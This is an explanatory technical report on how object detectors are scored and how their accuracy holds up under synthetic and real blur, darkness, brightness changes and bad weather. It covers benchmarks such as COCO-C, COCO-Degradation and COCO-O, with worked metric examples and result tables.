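# Object detectors under blur, low light and brightness changes, and whether synthetic augmentation carries over to real images

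## How detectors are scored, and what darkness and blur do to an image

An object detector is software that finds every object of certain kinds in an image and marks where each one is. Cars, security cameras and robots depend on detectors, which learn from photographs in which people have outlined the objects by hand. Most of those photographs are sharp and well lit, and detectors are less accurate on dark, over-bright or blurred images. A common remedy is to darken or blur the training images artificially and train again. This requires no new outlining, because the original outlines still fit the altered images. It is hard to establish whether the gain carries over to real photographs taken in the dark or while something was moving, partly because of how researchers score detectors and partly because of what happens inside a camera.

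### What a detector outputs

For each image, a detector outputs a list of objects, each with a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Nearly all current detectors start with a backbone, a neural network that turns the pixels into a coarser grid of features. The main families of detectors differ in how they use that grid.

Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object of any kind. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides over the features and rates nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position. A second stage takes the few hundred most promising boxes, assigns each a class and adjusts its edges. One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO network, which predicts boxes and classes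 for the whole image in a single pass. It ran at 45 frames per second, compared with 5 for Faster R-CNN with a large backbone, but misplaced more boxes. The YOLO name now covers a long line of fast detectors, including the family described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

The third family uses transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presents DETR, which fills each of 100 slots per image with either an object or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one slot, so DETR doesn't need the clean-up step that older designs use to delete duplicates when they produce several boxes for the same object.

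### From boxes to a score

Researchers decide whether a detector's box is good enough by comparing it with the box a human annotator drew. They measure the overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

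*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rest of the calculation. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a real object exceeds a threshold. Each real object can match only one detection, and any extra detection of it counts as an error. The evaluation pools the detections from all images, sorts them by confidence and goes down the list. At each step, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, after replacing each precision with the highest precision at that recall or above. The final score is the average AP across classes.

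Suppose a test set contains two cars and a detector outputs three boxes:

- Box A, confidence 0.9, covers the first car with an IoU of 0.92.
- Box B, confidence 0.8, sits on a shadow.
- Box C, confidence 0.6, covers the second car with an IoU of 0.67.

With the threshold at 0.50, A and C are correct. Precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.5, then 0.667 until recall reaches 1, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.833. This is AP50, which researchers usually write as 83.3. COCO AP, named after the dataset that introduced it, is the mean of the areas calculated at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

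| IoU thresholds | Correct boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | A and C | 83.3 |
| 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | A | 50.0 |
| 0.95 | none | 0 |

The mean is 58.3, so the same three boxes score 83.3 or 58.3 depending on the metric. These figures shift by a fraction of a point in COCO's software, which reads the curve at 101 recall levels (*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, 2023).

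The two scores also respond differently to a bad image. If blur softens the outline of the second car and the IoU of box C drops to 0.58, AP50 stays at 83.3 because the box still passes the loosest threshold, but COCO AP falls to 51.7. Neither score changes if darkness lowers every confidence without changing their order, for example by halving them all, although a car that ignores detections with confidence below 0.5 would then miss things it used to react to.

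Real detectors score around 20 points higher on AP50 than on COCO AP. Carion and colleagues report 40.2 COCO AP and 61.0 AP50 for one version of Faster R-CNN, and 43.5 and 63.8 for one version of DETR. The strongest detector compared in *YOLO26* (2026), a large transformer model called RF-DETR-XXL, reaches 59.9 COCO AP and 78.2 AP50. A reader who compared the older Faster R-CNN's AP50 of 61.0 with RF-DETR-XXL's COCO AP of 59.9 would wrongly conclude that Faster R-CNN was better.

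This mistake is easy to make because "mAP" (mean average precision) can refer to either score. Strictly, it means AP averaged over classes, but *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) points out that people use "AP" and "mAP" interchangeably for COCO. Some studies depart further from the standard. For example, *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP for persons only, with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.50. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) follows each dataset's convention, using AP50 for the older PASCAL VOC photographs and COCO AP for COCO, and labels both clearly. Its Faster R-CNN scores on clean images, 80.5 for PASCAL VOC and 36.3 for COCO, are therefore not on the same scale.

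A single average also doesn't show which objects a detector finds. In tests by Carion and colleagues, the basic DETR and a carefully tuned Faster R-CNN both score 42.0 COCO AP, but DETR scores higher on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). This difference could matter a good deal at night, when distant pedestrians are small and poorly lit.

### The photographs

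Much of the research uses three datasets. COCO (Lin, Maire and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO*, 2014) has 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, and most general-purpose detectors train on its 80 released object classes. ExDark (Loh and Chan, *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, 2018) has 7,363 real low-light photographs with bounding boxes for 12 classes. BDD100K (Yu, Chen and colleagues, *BDD100K*, 2018) has 100,000 driving videos from the United States, tagged by weather and time of day. About half were filmed at night.

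Loh and Chan found 565 low-light images in COCO, or 0.23 percent. A detector trained on COCO therefore learns from almost no dark images, which makes ExDark a natural choice for testing it in low light. However, Loh and Chan took some of ExDark's images from COCO and other public datasets, so a few of the test images may also be in the detector's training data.

### From the scene to the image file

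*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image defects by where they arise: the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing and compression, or later transmission.

The scene determines the amount of light and how unevenly it falls. ExDark distinguishes ten kinds of low light, including twilight, a single visible lamp, and objects in shadow on a bright day. An image of a street at night can include both a headlamp and an unlit pedestrian, so the pixels in a dark image are rarely all equally dim.

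A lens can focus sharply at only one distance, and a point nearer or farther away spreads into a small disc. This is defocus blur, and its strength depends on the focus setting, the depth of the scene and the width of the aperture, the opening that admits the light.

A camera's sensor collects light for the length of the exposure. Photons release electrons in each pixel, and the camera converts the number of electrons into a digital value. If an object or the camera moves during the exposure, the object's light lands on a row of neighbouring pixels, causing motion blur. The digital value also has a maximum, which is 16,383 in a typical 14-bit file. Overexposure happens when a bright area exceeds this limit. Its pixels all record the maximum value, and the file loses any detail in that area.

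The values at this point make up the RAW image. The image signal processor (ISP) turns them into an ordinary picture by adjusting colour and brightness and, in most cameras, smoothing away noise. The smoothing also removes fine texture, so a picture can look blurred even if the lens was in focus and nothing moved. Compression then discards more fine detail to save space.

### Why dark photographs are noisy and often blurred

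Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies from one exposure to the next, and between neighbouring pixels under the same light. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons on average, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1 percent, but if it collects only 100, the count varies by about 10, or 10 percent. The camera's electronics add readout noise, which does not shrink as the light dims. A dark photograph therefore has more noise relative to its signal, and brightening it afterwards amplifies both.

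Darkening a daylight picture therefore imitates night poorly unless the software also adds noise. Dividing every RAW value by ten turns a pixel of 10,000 electrons, give or take 100, into one of 1,000, give or take 10. A real exposure with a tenth of the light would give 1,000, give or take about 32, so the darkened picture has only about a third of the noise it should. Very dark examples are scarce even among RAW photographs that researchers collected for their difficult conditions. In the test images that Pais and colleagues used, fewer than 100 of the 9,650 annotated people average below 100 electrons per pixel.

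A photographer can compensate for low light in several ways, each with a drawback. A wider aperture lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. A higher gain, the ISO setting on a camera, brightens the picture without collecting more light. A longer exposure collects more light but is the usual source of blur at night. A car crossing the view at 10 metres per second moves 2 centimetres during an exposure of 1/500 of a second and 1 metre during an exposure of 1/10. Loh and Chan note that See-in-the-Dark, a dataset that pairs very dark pictures with long exposures of the same scene, contains no people or moving objects, because the method requires a still scene.

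### Natural and synthetic perturbations

The changes described so far are natural perturbations, which arise when a camera takes the picture. A synthetic perturbation is a change that software makes to a finished image to imitate a natural one. Benchmarks usually call it a "corruption" and offer it in five strengths, or severities. Researchers like synthetic perturbations because one clean photograph yields any number of degraded versions, and the annotations stay valid. The objects are also the same before and after, so any loss of accuracy comes from the perturbation alone.

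A synthetic test normally applies one change at a time, whereas in real photographs darkness, noise and motion blur occur together. A night image of a street also differs from a day image in its traffic, pedestrians and headlamp glare. Researchers use the broader term distribution shift for any difference between the images a detector trained on and those it processes in use, including all of these changes.

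Corruptions with the same name can also have different effects. Becker and colleagues applied two published versions of "Gaussian blur" to the same photograph and found that their severities 1 to 5 did not match. They also argue that a detector that works on artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on real defocus or motion blur. This is plausible because defocus varies with distance and motion blur has a direction, while a standard Gaussian blur affects the whole image uniformly.

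Synthetic distortions are sometimes classed as natural. Michaelis and colleagues include Foggy Cityscapes among their "natural distortions", but software added the fog to real street scenes. However realistic the fog looks, it is synthetic, so a detector that does well on it may still fail in real fog.

### Two questions, and a measure for one of them

Discussions of robustness often merge two questions. One is whether synthetic tests predict real performance, for example whether a detector that beats another on artificially darkened images also beats it at night. The other is whether synthetic training improves real performance, such as whether training a detector on artificially darkened images makes it better at night.

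The answers can differ. If detectors with stronger backbones do better on every kind of image, synthetic scores would rank detectors correctly even when training on synthetic darkness achieves nothing. Conversely, a detector trained on the perturbations used in a test can score well on it without improving on real photographs. To prevent this, Michaelis and colleagues bar the 15 corruptions in their benchmark from training and supply four others for development.

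In the same study, Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images restyled as paintings, and their detector scored higher on both synthetic corruptions and real night images. They took this as a sign that the two kinds of robustness are connected. The result is direct evidence that one form of training helped in both settings, but weaker evidence that a synthetic test would identify the better of two unrelated detectors. Establishing that requires a comparison across many models, ideally one that accounts for how well each performs on clean images.

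For the training question, a convenient measure is the gap reduction. It compares the distance between a detector's AP on clean images and its AP on real perturbed images, before and after retraining:

$$\text{gap reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{clean AP after} - \text{real AP after}}{\text{clean AP before} - \text{real AP before}}$$

Suppose a detector scores 50 on clean images and 30 on real dark ones, a gap of 20 points. After training with artificially darkened copies, it scores 49 and 35, a gap of 14. The gap reduction is 1 − 14/20, or 30 percent.

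Gap reduction should be reported with the clean and dark scores it is calculated from. If the retrained detector had scored 44 on clean images and still 30 on dark ones, the gap would also have shrunk to 14, again a 30 percent reduction, even though the detector had only become worse on clean images. A 100 percent reduction may be impossible with any training method, because a dark, noisy photograph holds less information about the scene than a clean one.

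## Tests on artificially degraded images

Calculating gap reduction requires annotated photographs taken in bad conditions, and few datasets have them. Most measurements of how much blur or lighting lowers a detector's accuracy come from an easier test, in which researchers degrade a standard set of clean images with software and compare the detector's scores on both versions.

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues created a benchmark for testing object detectors on artificially degraded images. They adapted it from ImageNet-C, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's benchmark for image classifiers, which name what an image shows without locating it.

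### Fifteen perturbations at five severities

The benchmark has 15 synthetic perturbations in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, glass, motion, zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog, brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression

The software applies each of 15 perturbations at five severities to every image in a test set. COCO's validation set has 5,000 images, so the degraded version, COCO-C, has 375,000. Michaelis and colleagues did the same with PASCAL VOC and with Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

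They summarise the results in two numbers, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC):

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{\text{sum of all } P_{c,s}}{75} \qquad\qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_\text{clean}}$$

$P_{c,s}$ is the detector's score under perturbation $c$ at severity $s$. With 15 perturbations and five severities, mPC is the average of 75 scores. rPC is mPC divided by the score on clean images. A detector that scores 40 on clean images and averages 22 on degraded ones has an mPC of 22 and an rPC of 55 percent. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC.

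Each perturbation has the same weight in mPC, so the score shows little about performance on any one of them. If a detector gained 5 points on each of the three noise perturbations and nothing on the other twelve, its mPC would rise by 1 point even though it handled blur no better. Assessing performance on blur therefore requires the separate blur scores.

The benchmark bans training on the 15 test perturbations. Earlier experiments with classifiers support this rule, because training on one type of corruption did not improve performance on others. The four perturbations set aside for tuning are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The tuning and test perturbations are not fully distinct, since Gaussian blur looks a lot like defocus blur.

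Only the perturbation differs between the two copies of an image, so the experimenter can plot the drop in the score against severity. But the size of the average drop depends on how strong the designers made the five severities, and gentler settings would have produced a higher rPC for every detector. An rPC of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that a detector loses half its accuracy on real blurred photographs, which the test doesn't include.

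### How the blur and brightness operators work

Each perturbation is a short function, or operator, that takes an image and a severity. For defocus blur, the published code replaces every pixel with the average of a disc around it. The disc's radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 at severity 5. Motion blur averages pixels along a short line. The line's angle is random for each image but constant within it, as if only the camera had moved. Zoom blur averages the image with slightly enlarged copies of itself. Glass blur randomly swaps neighbouring pixels, which looks like a view through frosted glass.

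These widths are fixed in pixels, whatever the size of the object. A disc with a radius of 10 pixels is 21 pixels across, enough to reduce a pedestrian 30 pixels tall to a smudge, while a car 300 pixels wide only loses its crisp edges. A real lens focused on the distant pedestrian could do the opposite, keeping the pedestrian sharp and blurring the nearby car.

The brightness operator lightens an image by converting each pixel to hue, saturation and value (a measure of lightness from 0 to 1). It then adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value, depending on severity, and caps the result at 1. At severity 5, a pixel with a value of 0.2 rises to 0.7, and every pixel that started at 0.5 or more ends at 1, so bright areas lose detail as they do in an overexposed photo. The imitation is crude, because a longer exposure multiplies the light and leaves a completely black area black, whereas the operator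 turns it grey.

The contrast operator doesn't imitate night either, because it pulls all pixels towards the image's average colour, leaving a flat grey picture of about the same overall brightness. The noise operators add the kind of noise found in night photographs, but mostly to well-lit images. In the copy of the ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, a software library, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 8 percent of the brightness range at severity 1 and 38 percent at severity 5. No operator both darkens an image and adds noise, so a high mPC is little evidence that a detector works at night.

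Other sets of operators cover lighting somewhat better. Becker and colleagues combined three sets in their 2026 benchmark, COCO-Degradation, and classified every operator by its visual effect.

| Set of operators | Number | Blur | Illumination or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C style, including the four for tuning | 19 | defocus, glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian | brightness |
| Distortions from research on perceived image quality | 24 | Gaussian, lens, motion | brighten, darken, mean shift |
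| Simulated camera faults | 16 | focus motor damage | too little or too much black-level correction, faulty lens-shading correction |

Only the image-quality set has an operator called "darken". It lowers pixel values without adding the noise of a real dark exposure.

### Losses in the 2019 tests

Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors that were standard in 2019. The table shows some of their COCO results and adds the loss in points. ResNet and ResNeXt are families of backbones, and the number after the name is the number of layers. A detector's head is the part after the backbone that outputs boxes and classes.

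| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7 |
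| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7 |

The basic Faster R-CNN lost half its score on degraded images. Stronger backbones raised rPC, the share of its clean score that a detector keeps, from 50.2 to 56.6 percent, which Michaelis and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Much of that rise comes from higher clean scores, because all four versions of Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points, which is a smaller share of 41.3 than of 36.3. Hybrid Task Cascade, which combines a strong backbone, a better head and extra training data, had by far the highest rPC but also lost 17.9 points. This near-constant loss appears in the averages across degradations but does not hold for the blur operators.

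Better detection heads helped less than better backbones. Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several steps, was tested with a ResNet-50 backbone. It scored almost the same on clean images as Faster R-CNN with the smaller ResNeXt-101, but 2.2 points lower on degraded ones. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that a head cannot recover information that the backbone failed to extract. Consistent with this, deformable convolutions, which let the backbone's filters adapt their shape, raised the scores of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 to 40.0 on clean images and 22.4 on degraded ones.

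Losses also depended heavily on the dataset. On Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 dropped from 36.4 to 12.2, an rPC of 33.4 percent. Its clean score was almost identical on COCO, which uses the same metric, so the rPC values for the two datasets can be compared fairly. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as an explanation for the drop. On PASCAL VOC, the same detector dropped from 80.5 to 48.6, an rPC of 60.4 percent, but part of that advantage may come from the more lenient metric, AP50.

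How much an operator changed the pixels was a poor guide to how much it harmed detection. Across the 15 operators on PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.45) in the unexpected direction, with detectors tending to retain slightly more of their score under operators that changed the pixels more. Brightness and fog alter the whole image but preserve local structure such as edges and texture. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but does drastic damage. This suggests that a uniform change in lightness is a fairly mild test. Real photographs taken in the dark also contain noise, which destroys local structure.

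### Simulated camera faults

Another benchmark simulates camera faults. The project page *real word corruptions* lists sixteen in three groups. Five affect the lens and sensor, including a damaged focus motor and an obstructed lens. Eight affect the ISP, for example wrong white balance, wrong gamma (the curve that sets how bright the midtones look) or a faulty conversion between colour spaces. Three affect the electronics that store and transmit the image. Software produces all sixteen, so they are synthetic in the terms used here, despite the phrase "real-world corruptions".

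The project applied the faults at five severities to COCO and BDD100K and tested twelve detectors, covering two-stage, one-stage and transformer designs. According to *systematic evaluation results*, the detectors are scored by corruption error averaged over the severities and the two datasets, so the figures cannot be compared directly with mPC or rPC. The project calls its degraded datasets COCO-C and BDD100K-C, but its COCO-C is a different dataset from the COCO-C by Michaelis and colleagues.

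Faults that change colours were especially harmful. This matters for cameras used at night, because street lamps tint a scene and the camera has to correct the tint. Most studies of low light vary only brightness. But the finding may partly reflect how strong the project made each fault. Becker and colleagues wrote their own versions of the operators and measured how much they alter COCO images. At severity 5, the faulty colour-space conversion changed pixel values more than four times as much as the damaged focus motor did. Pixel change is an unreliable guide to harm, as the 2019 tests showed, but with a gap that wide it is hard to conclude that detectors are inherently more sensitive to colour than to blur.

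Some of the twelve detectors were still vulnerable despite high mAP on clean images, so choosing a detector by its clean score is risky. Existing methods for improving robustness had limited effect on these faults.

### Tests on newer detectors

The detectors in the 2019 table are now several generations old. In COCO-Degradation, Becker and colleagues tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR. They applied one degradation operator at a time to all 5,000 COCO validation images. AP fell as severity rose, but the size of the drop varied greatly between operators, even at the same severity number. The four detectors followed the same general trends.

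Newer detectors can hold up fairly well over the five standard severities but fail sharply under stronger degradation. A detector that loses little accuracy at severity 5 may therefore still fail on the blur from a fast-moving camera, which may exceed the benchmark's strongest setting. A higher severity also does not always make the task harder. Becker and colleagues found that some low settings of the elastic transform, which warps the image, displace objects more than higher ones do.

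The same four detectors declined similarly in a test on mixed perturbations in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). Each image receives only one type of perturbation, which stays the same as severity increases. This requires far fewer images than applying every perturbation to every image, but the blurred images show different scenes from the noisy ones, so a comparison between blur and noise also compares different objects.

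Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, tested open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects described in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Their three main perturbations were motion blur, air turbulence and pixelation, none of which changes the lighting. To pixelate an image, they shrank it by a factor of $2^s$ at severity $s$, then enlarged it to its original size. At severity 3, for example, a 640 by 480 pixel image shrinks to 80 by 60. The enlargement interpolates smoothly between pixels, so the result looks more like heavy blur than a mosaic.

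The table shows COCO AP for some of these detectors on clean and pixelated images. Swin and EVA-02 are transformer backbones.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | Pixelated AP | Share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-L | convolutional | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22 |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56 |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67 |
| MM-GDINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71 |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet | 55.0 | 28.4 | 52 |
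| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 69 |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 85 |

YOLO-World-L and GLIP-T are almost equally accurate on clean images, but GLIP-T scores more than twice as high on pixelated ones. The two differ in several ways, including their training data. The three GLEE detectors are easier to compare because they share a design and training procedure. GLEE-Lite lost 26.6 points, GLEE-Plus 18.6 and GLEE-Pro 9.1. Their losses differed, unlike those of the 2019 Faster R-CNN versions, so the stronger backbones seem to provide robustness beyond what their higher clean scores explain.

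The three detectors with a Swin-L backbone, GLIP-L, MM-GDINO-L and GLEE-Plus, retained similar percentages (67, 71 and 69) despite their different heads and training data. Pathak and colleagues found this similarity for most groups of detectors with matching backbones, with 3 exceptions among 23.

Which property of a backbone helps is less clear. Larger detectors did better. On COCO, the correlation between size and share retained was 0.68 for pixelation and 0.77 for motion blur. Pathak and colleagues argue that depth matters more than size once a backbone is large enough. Swin-L and EVA-02 both have 24 blocks and performed about equally under turbulence and motion blur, even though EVA-02 has 50% more parameters. But under pixelation, GLEE-Pro with EVA-02 did much better than GLEE-Plus with Swin-L. The correlations include several versions of the same detectors, so they cover fewer independent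 cases than models.

The amount of pre-training data had only a weak to moderate relationship with robustness (0.35 for pixelation and 0.42 for motion blur). Pathak and colleagues also rewrote captions to mention that the picture was low-resolution, but GLIP's results barely changed. In the backbone, features of clean and pixelated images differed most in the early layers and overlapped more in the deeper ones. This fits the 2019 explanation that most of the damage happens before the features reach the head.

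Detectors lost the most accuracy on small objects. Under pixelation, they retained more of their accuracy on COCO objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels than on those smaller than 32 by 32. They also did better on images with only one or two objects. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 datasets, they retained about 60 percent of their score at severity 4, nearly twice the share on COCO. Only about 10 percent of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small, compared with 42 percent in COCO, and half its images contain a single object. A detector's rPC therefore depends on the test images as well as the detector. These results support the explanation that Michaelis and colleagues gave for the steep losses on Cityscapes, although neither study varied object size alone.

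### Which detectors lose the least

The studies appear to disagree about which family of detectors is the most robust. In the 2019 tests, one-stage RetinaNet and two-stage Faster R-CNN had nearly the same rPC when they used the same backbone. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) compares eleven detectors and reaches a similar conclusion. Two-stage detectors generally scored higher on both clean and degraded images, but the number of stages had no obvious effect on the share of its clean score that a detector kept. The camera-fault project, by contrast, recommends one-stage detectors across different settings, and found that transformer designs were less likely to miss objects. Pathak and colleagues found that large transformers clearly outperformed convolutional networks.

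Some of this disagreement arises because "transformer" can describe two parts of a detector. The original DETR has a transformer after an ordinary convolutional backbone, while GLIP and the larger GLEE models use a transformer as the backbone. RT-DETR's backbone is convolutional, like most of the layers in the YOLO models, so the similar declines Becker and colleagues observed don't contradict the advantage Pathak and colleagues found for transformer backbones. Both results make sense if robustness depends mainly on the backbone.

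The perturbations also differ. A detector can handle blur well but wrong colours badly, and the camera-fault project included eight ISP faults but only one kind of blur. Its recommendation of one-stage detectors may therefore not apply to moving cameras, even if it holds for broken ones.

The ranking of the same detectors on the same images can depend on the measure. In the 2019 table, Cascade R-CNN with ResNet-50 has a higher mPC than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 (20.1 against 18.2), but a slightly lower rPC (49.7 against 50.2 percent) and a larger loss in points (20.3 against 18.1). Cascade R-CNN is the better choice of the two for a camera that will produce such images, because it scores higher on them. However, its rPC and loss in points suggest that its more elaborate head does not make a detector less sensitive to degradation.

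## Tests on real dark, blurred and bad-weather images

A detector's score on degraded copies of COCO matters mainly as a guide to how well it will do on real photographs taken in the dark, in bad weather or with a moving camera. This is difficult to test directly because researchers can't remove the darkness from a night photograph to get a clean copy of the same scene. They usually compare two sets of images that show different things, and then have to work out how much of the difference in score comes from the conditions and how much from the scenes.

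### COCO-O

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *COCO-O* from web images, which they found by searching for the names of COCO's 80 object classes combined with words such as "cartoon" or "fog". The dataset has 6,782 images and 26,624 boxes in six domains. The table lists each domain with the COCO AP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scores 37.4 on COCO itself.

| Domain | Images | Faster R-CNN AP |
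|---|---|---|
| Weather (rain, snow, fog) | 961 | 25.1 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 |
| Handmake (origami, toys, sculpture) | 961 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 |

Only the weather domain in COCO-O resembles the natural perturbations this report covers. The other five domains contain 86 percent of the images and test whether a detector trained on photographs recognises, for example, a drawing or folded-paper model of a dog. Mao and colleagues did not include domains for darkness or blur because others had already studied them, but some of the weather images are dark, such as those of cars on a rainy night.

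This detector's overall COCO-O score, the plain average of the six domains, is 16.4. That is 56 percent below its COCO score, but the loss on the weather images alone is 33 percent, so treating COCO-O as a test of poor visibility would greatly exaggerate the effect of bad weather. The loss in real bad weather is also smaller than the average loss under synthetic perturbations in the 2019 tests, where a nearly identical detector lost about half its score. This comparison is loose because the synthetic severities are arbitrary and the weather images show different scenes from COCO.

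### Effective robustness

Detectors that do better on COCO tend to do better on COCO-O too, so a high COCO-O score may only reflect a good detector. To separate the two, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors. The line has a slope of 0.45, meaning that each extra point on COCO typically came with 0.45 points on COCO-O. Effective robustness (ER) is the distance above that line:

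$$\text{ER} = \text{AP}_\text{COCO-O} - 0.45 \times \text{AP}_\text{COCO}$$

For Faster R-CNN, the line predicts 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.83. The actual average is 16.42 (rounded to 16.4), so the effective robustness is 16.42 − 16.83 = −0.41. This detector does almost exactly as well as its clean score predicts.

The slope of 0.45 applies only to the average of all six domains. Putting the weather score into the same formula gives 25.1 − 16.83 = +8.3, but this high value only reflects that weather is easier than tattoos and sketches. Mao and colleagues published no separate line for weather, so for questions about visibility it is safer to compare the weather scores of detectors with similar clean scores.

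### Backbones, DETR and pre-training

The next table does this for some of the detectors that Mao and colleagues tested, and adds the share of its clean score that each detector retained on weather images. PVTv2-B2 is a transformer backbone, like Swin-T, and Deformable DETR is a successor to DETR.

| Detector | Backbone | COCO AP | Weather AP | Share retained (%) | ER (all domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
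| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 25.1 | 67 | −0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 30.3 | 77 | +1.37 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 42.5 | 34.2 | 80 | +1.94 |
| Faster R-CNN | PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 83 | +4.33 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.3 | 27.8 | 69 | +0.02 |
| DETR | convolutional | 42.0 | 30.0 | 71 | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | convolutional | 44.5 | 30.2 | 68 | −1.49 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-101 added 2.0 points on COCO and 5.2 in bad weather. The more elaborate Cascade head added 2.9 on COCO but only 2.7 in bad weather. Better backbones also helped more than better heads in the synthetic tests, so that result holds on real images.

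Mao and colleagues also concluded that detection transformers (DETR and its relatives) are more fragile than older designs. They suspect that DETR's learned object slots depend too heavily on the training images, but leave the cause open. There is little evidence that transformers are more fragile in bad weather. DETR's low effective robustness comes largely from sketches, where it scores 9.0, and cartoons, where it scores 12.3. On weather images it scores 30.0, well above the basic Faster R-CNN. A fairer comparison is a Faster R-CNN with extra pre-training, which scores 42.1 on COCO and 30.1 on weather, practically the same as DETR. Deformable DETR looks a little weak, because it is better than both on clean images but no better in rain and snow.

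Pre-training means training a network on another dataset before the main one. Mao and colleagues varied it while keeping Faster R-CNN and its ResNet-50 backbone fixed:

| Pre-training | COCO AP | Weather AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 23.3 |
| Backbone on ImageNet-1K (standard) | 37.4 | 25.1 |
| Backbone on ImageNet-21K | 38.9 | 30.1 |
| Backbone on ImageNet-1K, then whole detector on Objects365 | 42.1 | 30.1 |

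ImageNet is a dataset of labelled photographs for classification, and its 21K version is much larger than its 1K version. Objects365 is a large detection dataset. Each addition raised the weather score by 5.0 points, but ImageNet-21K raised the clean score by only 1.5 points, while Objects365 raised it by 4.7. Showing the backbone more kinds of photographs therefore helped mostly in bad weather. The same change to RetinaNet raised its weather score by 3.0 points and its COCO score by 1.7. Training longer on COCO raised clean scores but showed no trend towards higher effective robustness.

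The best of 53 strong detectors tested on COCO-O used EVA, a backbone with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Mao and colleagues warn that such models may have seen similar images during training, since a large training set collected from the web will probably include snowy streets and cartoons. If so, the score reflects what the model has already learned and is weak evidence of how it would handle new conditions.

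### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The largest models have since closed the gap between their scores on COCO and COCO-O. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a backbone with 7 billion parameters. Its developers froze the backbone and trained a small DETR-style detector on top of it. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that finds and outlines whatever a short phrase describes. The effective robustness of the last three models in the table is calculated from the formula.

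| Model | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 | 36.8 |
| PEspatial with DETA | 65.3 | 64.0 | 34.7 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 | 34.3 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 30.3 |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 45.7 | 35.3 | 14.7 |

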